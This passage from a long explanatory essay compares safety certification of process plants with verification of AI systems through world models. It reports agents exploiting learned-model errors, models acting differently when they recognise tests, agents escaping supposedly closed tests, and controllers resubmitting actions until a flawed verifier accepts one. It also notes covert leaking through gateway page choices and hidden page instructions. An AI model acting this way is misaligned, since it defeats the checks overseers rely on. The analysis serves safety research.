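Similar plans also tend to share errors, which weakens the effect. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all 100 plans, the search inflates the estimate by about 1.25 instead of 2.5. But the shared error remains whichever plan the optimiser picks.

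The same thing happens with safety limits. Suppose a verifier accepts a plan if its predicted peak temperature is at least 3 °C below the limit, and the model's error has a standard deviation of 1 °C. A plan that would actually reach the limit has a 1 in 740 chance of passing, so about 13 of every 10,000 such plans would pass.

A sound bound avoids this problem. If the real temperature stays below the model's upper bound for every plan, it does so for the chosen plan, however many plans the optimiser compared. The tank model's allowance of 0.10 cubic metres a second for net inflow is a sound bound as long as no sequence of valve movements can produce more.

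A bound that is only almost always right doesn't have this property. Suppose it fails on one plan in 10,000, independently:

| Plans searched | Average overrating of the best-looking plan | Chance that the bound fails on at least one plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 99.995% |

In a search of 100,000 plans, the bound fails on about ten. The optimiser is likely, though not certain, to choose one of them, because a plan whose bound is too low looks safer than it is, which lets the optimiser push it closer to a profitable limit.

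This also limits what engineers can conclude from random sampling. The 59 successful runs of a reactor code support a claim about accidents drawn at random. They would support a much weaker claim if somebody had searched for the accident most likely to expose an error.

### A real-time optimiser with a missing term

Process engineers met this problem long before AI researchers did. The refinery optimisers described earlier refit their models to fresh measurements before each run. According to *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020), refitting leads to the plant's true optimum only if some set of parameter values gives the model the same optimum as the plant. A model with a missing term may have no such values.

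Take an invented reactor, and let u be its temperature above 200 °C in tens of degrees. Its profit, in thousands of dollars a day, is

plant profit = 8u − 0.6u² − 0.4u²

The term 0.6u² is the cost of heating. The reactor also makes 0.4u² tonnes of an unwanted by-product a day, which costs $1,000 a tonne. The plant's permit allows 8 tonnes of by-product a day. The best temperature is 240 °C (u = 4), where the plant earns $16,000 a day and makes 6.4 tonnes of by-product.

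The optimiser's model leaves out the by-product:

model profit = a × u − 0.6u²

Before each run, the software adjusts a until the model matches the measured profit. It then moves the plant to the model's best temperature and repeats. The process settles at 250 °C with a = 6. There the model predicts a profit of $15,000, which is what the plant earns, and a lower profit at any other temperature. But the plant is earning $1,000 a day less than it could and making 10 tonnes of by-product, 2 more than its permit allows. A monitor that compared predicted with measured profit would not detect either problem.

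Cadavid (2016), in *An Improved Iterative Real-time Optimization Scheme for Slow Processes*, likewise warns that real optimisers with an inaccurate model may miss the plant's optimum and may violate its constraints.

### Correcting the optimisation instead of the model

*Modifier adaptation* is a method for such cases. *On the equivalence between the modifier-adaptation and trust-region frameworks* (2013) traces it to work by Roberts in 1978, with its modern form dating from the 2000s. The engineer keeps the wrong model and adds a correction, based on how the plant's profit changes when the temperature changes slightly:

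modifier = slope of plant profit − slope of model profit

At 250 °C the model's slope is 0, which is why the optimiser stays there. The plant's slope is −2, because a slightly higher temperature would lower the profit. The modifier is therefore −2, and the optimiser now maximises

6u − 0.6u² − 2u

This moves the plant to 233 °C. Repeating the measurement and correction gives 244, 237 and 242 °C, as the temperature approaches 240 °C.

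The method corrects constraints in a similar way, using both their measured values and their slopes. The model contains no by-product, but the plant makes 10 tonnes at 250 °C, and this rises by 4 tonnes for every 10 °C. The corrected constraint is

10 + 4 × (u − 5) ≤ 8

which allows temperatures up to 245 °C. At that temperature the plant would really make 8.1 tonnes, slightly too much, because the correction is a straight line and the real relationship curves. So the correction is accurate near the point where somebody measured it, but it isn't a sound bound. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) also points out that the method doesn't identify a better model of the plant. After any number of corrections, the reactor model still has no equation for the by-product.

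*Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* calls measuring the plant's slopes the method's "biggest burden", apart from choosing how cautiously to apply each correction. Someone has to change each setting in turn, wait for the plant to settle and compare the results. If a plant has ten settings and takes four hours to settle after each change, measuring all the slopes once takes 40 hours. A refinery that changes its crude oil every week would manage about four corrections before it had to start again.

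Noise makes this worse. Suppose each profit measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of $100 a day. If engineers compare two temperatures 1 °C apart, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of about $140 a day per °C, which could easily hide a true slope of −$200. A 5 °C step reduces that standard deviation to about $28, but a larger step costs more profit, and the experiment might break a constraint.

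These experiments are probably the main reason the method is rare in industry. Oliveira da Silva, in *Integration of Economic MPC and Modifier Adaptation in Slow Dynamic Processes*, writes that commercial applications use conventional real-time optimisation. *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes* (2021) says that most implementations rely on heuristics and trial and error.

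Oliveira da Silva tried to avoid the waiting by estimating the corrections while the plant was still changing. This brought a simulated reactor close to its true optimum and raised the profit of a laboratory plant in which software imitated part of the chemistry. It helped only in some cases in a virtual copy of a Spanish refinery's propane-propylene column.

Modifier adaptation has a more basic limit for certification, which is that it may discover a violated constraint only after the plant has violated it. A company may accept two extra tonnes of by-product for a day, but it can't accept an explosion as a way to learn about a constraint. The method does measure the plant at the point the optimiser has chosen, and AI researchers have found that learned world models need similar measurements.

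### Agents trained inside a learned model

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The rule it learns for turning observations into actions is called its *policy*. Real trials can be slow or dangerous, so researchers sometimes train the agent inside a learned world model. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller this way and saw it exploit the model's errors. They countered this by adding noise to the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits their paper and another from 2019 with establishing the phrase "model exploitation", though similar complaints go back to the 1990s.

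The problem hasn't gone away. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) trained a policy for a battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. The policy learned only inside a model of the game, in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps. Kieto then tested it in the real game against the built-in opponent.

In two training runs, the policy improved until it won about 30 of 60 real games. It then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates, and this happened repeatedly. No quantity that Kieto measured inside the model tracked the collapse. The model gave the agent too much reward for safe play and penalised deaths, so the agent was learning to stop fighting. This was easy to see in the real game, because kills and deaths fell along with wins.

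On the games used to train it, the model predicted about the right number of fallen towers. On the final policy's own games, it predicted 1.79 times as many as really fell. After 200 steps, its predictions of hero and tower health were worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Retraining the model on the policy's newest real games cut the ratio of predicted to actual fallen towers to 1.16. In a controlled comparison, policies trained in the original model won 49 percent of their real games, and policies trained in the retrained model won 58 percent.

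But the collapses occurred even while the model was being retrained. Kieto also had to remove the penalty for deaths and keep the policy close to the version that had done best in real games. The final policy won 70 percent of its real games on one side of the map. On the other side it won none, but neither did the supplied opponent when it played itself. These results come from one game and one opponent, with few repeated runs, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings. The method also used about 46,000 real games, and a plant operator can't run that many emergencies to find out whether a controller has started to exploit its model.

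### Can a better model prevent exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks policy A above policy B when B is really better. The paper proves that if an agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, such a pair exists even when the model's prediction error is low. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all policies correctly, or when all policies are equally good in the model or in reality.

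The theorem covers only systems with finitely many states and actions. It also doesn't say that the wrongly ranked pair differs by much, or that an optimiser will find it. The paper therefore also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before a large wrong ranking becomes possible. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the designers will tolerate a wrong ranking as long as the model and reality don't both put the gap above one step's full reward. If δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states, the formula reduces to

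safe horizon = 1 + 1 ÷ √δ

The agent can safely plan about 11 steps ahead if the model's error is 0.01, and about 101 steps if the error is 0.0001. Planning ten times as far therefore requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. The error must be that small for every state and action, including those nobody has tried.

Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards when a controller swung up a two-part pendulum, and suggests this is because the controller looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Predictive controllers in plants replan in the same way. But a short horizon can miss harms that develop slowly. A controller that looks ten minutes ahead can't foresee a tank overflowing in an hour, though a rule that keeps enough room in the tank can help prevent it.

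The theorem isn't an argument against sound bounds, because verification only has to show that each accepted policy stays within the limit, not which of two policies is better. The tank model with a net inflow of 0.10 may rank two filling schedules wrongly and still correctly predict that neither causes an overflow.

Training in a learned model has also worked in some cases. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy for 200 steps inside a model that generates video of what the robot's cameras would see. In a separate physics simulator, the policy's success rate rose from 61.7 to 73.2 percent. The learned model's estimate rose from 60.1 to 71.9 percent, slightly too low both before and after training. This is good evidence that a short search needn't end up exploiting the model's errors. But the test used a physics simulator in place of a real robot, and Davies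 and colleagues say it remains open whether the result holds on one.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes driving policies that the company comma.ai trained in two kinds of simulator and then released to drivers. One simulator shifted recorded camera images to show the road from a slightly different position. This created visual flaws that depended on how far the car had moved from its recorded path, and the policy used those flaws to predict the correct action. The developers reduced its use of the flaws by limiting how much information from the images reached the part of the policy that chooses actions. The other simulator was a learned world model, and Goff and colleagues don't report the same problem there.

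Over about two months, 500 users had the policy from the learned model switched on for 52 percent of the distance they drove, compared with 48 percent for the other policy. These figures show that people found both policies useful, but the paper gives no accident rates, and a human driver supervised throughout.

The same study shows that passive data can be misleading. A third policy, trained only on recorded drives, predicted human trajectories more accurately than the other two. But it passed 5 of 24 lane-keeping tests when steering a simulated car, while the others passed all 24.

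### Robot and driving policies scored in a model and in reality

Many recent papers use a learned world model only to score policies trained outside it, often with impressive results. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, compared eight robot policies in a video model and in more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the policies accurately and exposed dangerous behaviour, such as a robot closing a laptop on a pair of scissors, which the team then reproduced with props. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the company's own report, found that six driving policies ranked the same in its model as in road tests for two kinds of failure, hazardous lane changes and late braking.

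A model can rank policies well and still predict the wrong success rates. The Gemini team's model predicted rates that were too low. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) the simulated scores were slightly too high, and in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) both models tested made the tasks easier than they really were. *PlayWorld* (2026) shows that a video model can generate a success that the robot's actions wouldn't have produced, which is one way scores become too high. If a model overrated every policy by 15 percentage points, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the real ones. That error hardly matters for choosing between policies, but a certificate usually needs an actual failure rate.

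More importantly, these policies hadn't trained inside the models that scored them, so they'd had no opportunity to find the models' errors. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the model received each policy's sequence of actions and only had to predict what followed. Across six policies, its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. This is close to testing a simulator on a plant's operating records. It's a demanding test of prediction, but it gives little evidence of how accurately the model would score a policy that had trained against it for weeks.

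A high realism score is no substitute for testing directly whether a system will exploit a world model's errors. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that a traffic model that scores well on a standard measure of realism may still be a poor place to train a driving policy. Certifiers could let an optimiser search the world model for as long as the real system will, try the plans it ranks highest under safe conditions, and compare the results with the model's predictions. Trying randomly chosen plans would mostly miss the errors that the system would exploit.

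### Systems that can tell a test from real use

A refinery optimiser exploits its model's errors without distinguishing the model from the plant. Some AI systems can distinguish a test from real use, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked language models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has since become more common for models to make this distinction.

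In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The OpenAI models they studied took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated.

This weakens the proof premise, the claim that the controller always meets the specification in the model, wherever the evidence for it comes from testing. A system that behaves well in 10,000 simulated emergencies may have recognised all of them as simulations, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't rule that out.

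Checking each proposed action avoids this problem because the verifier evaluates the action, not the system's record. Its calculation is the same whether or not the controller treats the situation as a test, and a year of perfect behaviour would not change it. This is probably the best argument for the gatekeeper design, and a good reason to prefer it to a certificate based on past behaviour.

The check still depends on the coverage premise, which model exploitation threatens. A controller that keeps submitting proposals until one passes is searching for the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier wrongly accepts one unsafe action in 10,000, a controller that can submit 100,000 of them will very probably get one through. Designers can limit the number of attempts and treat a run of rejections as an alarm. These measures won't stop a controller that can search its own copy of the world model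 without submitting anything, so the bound itself has to be sound.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed cases in which AI agents in supposedly closed tests had reached real systems outside. Such cases affect the domain premise that the real system stays within the conditions the model covers. Checking proposed actions helps much less here, because the verifier can judge only actions that pass through it, and only by effects that the world model includes. If the model treats the test as closed, the proof doesn't account for outside connections. Somebody has to look for them in the actual equipment and software before the first test, and again whenever either changes.

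## Where a process plant is the easier case and where it is the harder one

An engineer can look for unlisted connections to a storage tank by following every pipe to its end, but nobody can follow every connection of an AI system with internet access. The table lists this and seven other advantages of plants, with the nearest substitute for each in three kinds of AI work.

| Feature of a plant | What its model gains | AI that writes code | AI that advises people | AI that acts online |
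|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of variables | Engineers can check the list against the equipment | The list ends where the program calls other software | The reader's health, money and plans, and everyone they tell | Every machine and person it can reach |
| Conservation laws | An unlisted flow shows up as an imbalance | Exact rules for memory and data types, inside the program only | None | Counts of money, requests and data sent |
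| Limited actions | Each valve moves between 0 and 100 percent | Any text, though a sandbox can limit its effects | Any sentence | Whatever its permissions allow |
| Chosen sensors | Designers measure what the limits depend on | Logs, which are cheap to add | Complaints and surveys, often months later | Its own logs, but rarely other people's |
| Slow changes | Operators have minutes to respond | Milliseconds once it runs, but unlimited time beforehand | The reader may act at once | Seconds |
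| Numerical limits | "Below 4 metres" | Exact requirements, if someone can write them | No agreed measure of harm | Spending caps and lists of permitted sites |
| Known safe state | Shut the inlet | Don't run the code, or restore the old version | Decline to answer, which can also do harm | Disconnect, though sent messages stay sent |
| Few people who adapt | Trained operators follow procedures | Attackers study the released code | Readers change what they do and ask | Users, attackers and other AI systems all respond |

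A limited range of actions helps a verifier mainly because similar actions have similar effects. If a tank is safe with a valve 40 percent open and with it 50 percent open, a bound on how fast the flow changes with valve position can show that the tank is safe at every position in between. Code lacks this continuity, because one wrong character can turn a correct program into a dangerous one. But code does nothing until somebody runs it, so a verifier can spend a week checking a program that will finish in a second.

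The lack of conservation laws is harder to make up for. At Texas City, a mass balance would have exposed the false level reading without a better model of the tower. Similarly, if a machine on a computer network has sent more data than its approved connections account for, it must have another connection. But copying a file, unlike removing liquid from a tank, leaves the original in place, so you can't detect a copy by counting what remains.

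The replacements in the table are weakest for advice. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the reader's situation.

### What software developers can do that plant engineers can't

Plants are harder in other ways. Each is unique, experiments are expensive, instruments are sparse and equipment wears out.

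For the storage tank, showing that model errors were rare enough for a one-year guarantee took about 2.6 million hours of observation. A developer with 10,000 copies of a software test environment could collect that many hours in 11 days. But all the copies share the same omissions, so those hours support a guarantee only if the test environment behaves like the real one. Developers can also restore a copy to the moment before a failure, change one thing and run it again. The reactor tests at LOFT, which cost about $11 million each, could not be rerun this way.

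Software doesn't corrode, and when it changes, a certifier can find out by checking a cryptographic fingerprint of the installed version.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes worlds written as programs, where an AI agent plans with the same program that determines what happens. The coverage premise holds automatically there because the model is the environment, but this is possible only in domains that people can specify completely.

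*Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system meant to come closer to handling an unknown environment. The system explores small puzzle worlds, infers rules from what happens, and proves results from those rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. If a prediction fails, the developers can trace it to a particular rule. But these worlds have discrete actions and immediate, visible feedback. A plant has hidden conditions, delays and chance events, and how well the method handles them is still unknown.

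### A formally verified firewall

A firewall decides which packets (small units of data) may enter a network, and it is close to the ideal case for a proof. Wang, Pan and Appel (2024), in *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing*, verified a firewall that runs on a programmable network switch. When a computer inside the network sends a packet out, the firewall stores the destination address. It drops an incoming packet unless the sender's address is stored.

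The specification describes this behaviour for a whole stream of packets. Wang and colleagues derived the world model, a formal description of the programming language and the switch's other components, from the manufacturer's documentation. Where the documentation didn't define a component's exact behaviour, they assumed only the minimum the component must do.

The firewall also has to delete old addresses every 10 milliseconds. An earlier proof therefore assumed that packets never arrived more than 10 milliseconds apart, which might be false when traffic is light. Wang and colleagues removed the assumption by having the switch generate an extra packet every 10 milliseconds. A plant engineer usually can't guarantee such an assumption by changing the design and can only monitor whether it holds.

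The proof also revealed a bug that tests had missed. In one of the two verified programs, the programmer had forgotten to give a field a starting value. The program worked because the existing compiler, which translates it for the switch, happened to set the field to zero. But the language allows a compiler to leave any value there, so a future compiler could have made the program fail. The proof exposed this because it covered every value.

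The effects a model is most likely to miss lie below the level it describes or outside its scope. The switch might not behave as described in its manual. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. *Protocols to Code* (2024), which describes a verified internet router, assumes that the compiler, operating system and hardware are correct and that its model of the attacker covers real attackers. In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), the installed version of a well-known verified operating-system core includes unverified start-up code and device drivers, so it isn't the fully verified version. A firewall that meets its specification will still admit a harmful file if someone inside the network asked for it.

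The fallback is to drop every packet. This protects the network, but if the connection carries commands to a power station, the station must be able to run without them.

### An AI agent that sets chemical doses at a waterworks

A verified firewall of the kind ARIA has considered might protect a waterworks from attack over the internet, but it wouldn't show that the chemical doses are right. Suppose an AI agent decides how much chlorine to add to drinking water. The numbers in this example are invented.

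Some of the chlorine reacts with impurities, and the rest stays in the water to kill germs. The world model is

remaining chlorine = dose − amount that reacts

and the specification is that between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre must remain. If the impurities use up between 0.5 and 2.5 milligrams, any dose from 2.7 to 4.5 is safe. After heavy rain they might use up as much as 5. The dose must then be at least 5.2 in case they do, and at most 4.5 in case they use only 0.5. No dose passes. Better measurement solves this, because a safe dose exists whenever the operators know the reacting amount to within a range of 3.8 milligrams.

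A model trained on the plant's records could get the effect of the chlorine dose backwards. Suppose operators added 3 milligrams in clear weather, of which 2 reacted and 1 remained. After rain they added 5, of which 4.5 reacted and 0.5 remained. A model fitted only to the doses and the remaining chlorine would predict that adding more leaves less. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) warns that predicting what usually happens is different from knowing what a deliberate change would do. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) adds that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe, since errors can also enter through sensors, memory or later updates.

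The world model is likely to leave out delivery errors. If a driver fills the chlorine tank with a different chemical, the balance has no term for it. The chlorine reading falls, and the agent responds by pumping in more of the wrong chemical. A separate trip could stop the pump whenever it speeds up and the reading still falls. A small pump also limits the damage, but only at normal flow. A pump that can add at most 4.5 milligrams per litre at a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour could add up to 22.5 milligrams per litre if the flow fell to 100 cubic metres an hour.

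Stopping the pump isn't a complete fallback, because untreated water is dangerous too. The works would also have to close its outlet and supply the town from stored water. If it has 4,000 cubic metres stored and the town uses 500 an hour, operators have eight hours to fix the problem. That is much longer than the 180 seconds in the tank example, but this safe state lasts only until the stored water runs out.

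### A research agent with internet access

Suppose an AI agent searches the internet, runs programs and writes reports. A world model of everything it might affect would have to include other people's computers and the people who read its reports. Nobody knows how to write such a model so that it is both sound and useful.

Developers can instead make the agent send every request through a gateway and certify the gateway. The world model then covers the gateway's software, and the specification might limit the agent to reading pages from 1,000 approved sites and forbid it to log in, post or pay. This is about as provable as the firewall.

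But the requests carry information. If the agent can choose among 1,000 pages each time, every choice conveys about 10 bits. After 10,000 requests, it could, without breaking a rule, have passed about 12 kilobytes to anyone who can see which pages it asked for. Opening a link on some websites also takes an action, such as confirming an order. A page can contain hidden instructions that change what the agent does next. The gateway's specification doesn't cover any of these effects or what readers do with a finished report.

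The fallback is to disconnect the agent, which stops new requests but doesn't recall ones already sent. Developers could hold risky requests for an hour so that somebody can review them. This would give people some of the time to intervene that they have in a slow-moving plant, but it would also slow the agent down.

### People as a set of possible behaviours

The proof about the firewall held for any value the compiler might leave in a field, so it did not depend on predicting which one. Dalrymple and colleagues' sets of possible human behaviour are *nondeterministic* in the same sense, because the world model assigns no probabilities to the behaviours in a set. Adding a behaviour to a set can rule out more actions but can never make a ruled-out action pass.

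Following another car shows how the width of the set affects usefulness. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculate how far back a car must stay if the driver ahead may brake suddenly. When both cars travel at speed v,

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − v² ÷ (2B)

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is how hard it then brakes, and B is the hardest braking the model allows for the car ahead. Take a speed of 30 metres a second, a response time of half a second, an a of 2 and a b of 6 metres per second squared. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps this gap, the results are:

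| Hardest braking allowed for the car ahead (m/s²) | Gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | 3,000 |
| 8 | 39 | 2,450 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,950 |
| No limit | 95 | 1,080 |

Allowing for a car ahead that can stop instantly, as in the last row, cuts the traffic the road can carry to little more than a third of that in the first row. Even that assumption doesn't cover a driver who reverses or swerves in from another lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a car surrounded by others can't rule out a crash, so a car can be sure of meeting a "no crash" specification only by staying off the road.

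They respond by narrowing both the set and the specification. Regulators would fix reasonable values for braking and response times, and the car would have to avoid *causing* an accident. This makes driving possible, but it makes the braking limit partly a social rule, and the proof no longer holds if a driver brakes harder than the rule allows. A government can at least persuade or punish drivers to keep them within the limit, but it has no such influence over a blocked pipe.

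Robots in crowds have the same problem at lower speeds. If a pedestrian might run 3 metres a second in any direction, two seconds later she could be anywhere in a circle of 113 square metres. If the model assumes that she walks at up to 1.5 metres a second and stays within 30 degrees of her current direction, the area shrinks to under 5. Allowing for the full circle is safer but may leave the robot nowhere to go, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) reports that robots froze completely at 0.55 people per square metre in one experiment, and that another found a threefold loss of performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55. The set of positions a robot allows for can therefore be too wide for practical use well before it rules out every action.

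One compromise is to start with a narrow set and widen it when a person does something unexpected. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022), a robot did this when a simulated person left the direct path to her goal. The robot then changed course to avoid her. Like any runtime monitor, this method reacts only after something unexpected happens, so the robot needs enough room to stay safe until it responds.

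Physical limits keep these sets manageable. A pedestrian can't run 50 metres a second, for example. What readers do with advice has no comparable limit. Suppose an AI system tells people to descale a kettle with vinegar. A reader might mix the vinegar with bleach, which releases a poisonous gas. The system could add a warning, but a reader could ignore it. If the set includes everything a reader could do, almost no useful advice passes.

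Developers could leave out readers who ignore warnings, but then they need evidence of how rare such readers are. People react to the system itself, so a new system needs new evidence about them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator might predict accidents very accurately for one self-driving system and still fail for its successor, if the successor occasionally confuses human drivers by doing something odd.

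### One plan that works and every plan that harms

Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if AI is capable enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. The inference has an obvious weakness, since a planner needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan.

The best support for the inference comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that someone who only watches which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out how the environment behaves. If an action really leads to a certain result with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

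√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model is more accurate when the agent makes longer plans and gets better results. Their proof assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, and that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes act at random, but it still assumes finitely many states and fixed probabilities.

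A safety certificate is mostly about unlikely events, such as a blocked outlet, and the formula can permit an error much larger than their probability. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and an agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success on goals of 101 steps. The formula allows an error of about 0.0015, which is 15 times the probability, so even an estimate of zero would be allowed. The agent would have to do equally well on goals of about 22,000 steps to bring the permitted error down to 1 in 10,000. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with limited skill need not learn some unlikely transitions.

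A dangerous agent also doesn't have to be as general as the theorem requires. Suppose a building has 1,000 doors and a burglar knows of one that never locks. He can get in every night without knowing anything about the other 999. A guard who could read his mind would know to secure only that door, but the guard needs to know about all 1,000 to guarantee that nobody can enter. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly says that an agent's world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment.

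Reliable success doesn't prove that the agent has a good model. Suppose an agent's model is so poor that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working. If failures have no consequences and the attempts are independent, the agent has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. Its reliability comes from feedback. A verifier can't learn by trial and error in the same way when each failure is an accident.

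Dalrymple and colleagues' argument answers critics who say that the world is too chaotic to predict. If plans often work, the world is regular enough for some useful models. Defenders can also limit what they have to model. For example, a developer could send an agent's traffic through one gateway. Such limits are a better reason for optimism than the agent's own skill, because they reduce the number of harmful plans that the model has to cover.

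### Which plant lessons carry over

Terms missing from the world model are a bigger concern outside process plants, because there is more to overlook and there may be no mass balance to reveal an omission. Safeguards that don't depend on the world model therefore matter more there, but fewer of them are available ready-made.

Shared errors are also a bigger problem for AI systems. Most mistakes about a particular plant affect only that plant, but thousands of AI systems might be trained and tested in one learned environment. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* warns that a flaw in such an environment can spread to every certification based on it. A rule like the American one that requires reactor owners to report errors in their accident models would be even more useful here, provided certifiers know which systems relied on each model.

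The lessons about drift and model exploitation apply more strongly wherever people or other AI systems adapt. An attacker, unlike a fouled heat exchanger, looks for weaknesses in the controller.

The cost of experiments is a less serious problem for software than for a process plant, as long as developers can copy and reset the relevant environment. It is nearly as serious for the waterworks, and for any effect that depends on real people. Start-up is also less of a problem for software, because developers can start a program in isolation many times before connecting it to anything. Physical wear matters only for the hardware.

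Some plant methods don't carry over to AI systems at all. Engineers can estimate how often valves stick by counting failures in similar valves, but a year without an attack puts no upper limit on the chance of one next year, because the attacker may have been waiting for a better opportunity. The published figures for how fast predictive controllers lose their value, or how much riskier start-up is, can't be used to set the expiry date on an AI system's certificate, because they describe particular kinds of equipment and the companies that run them.
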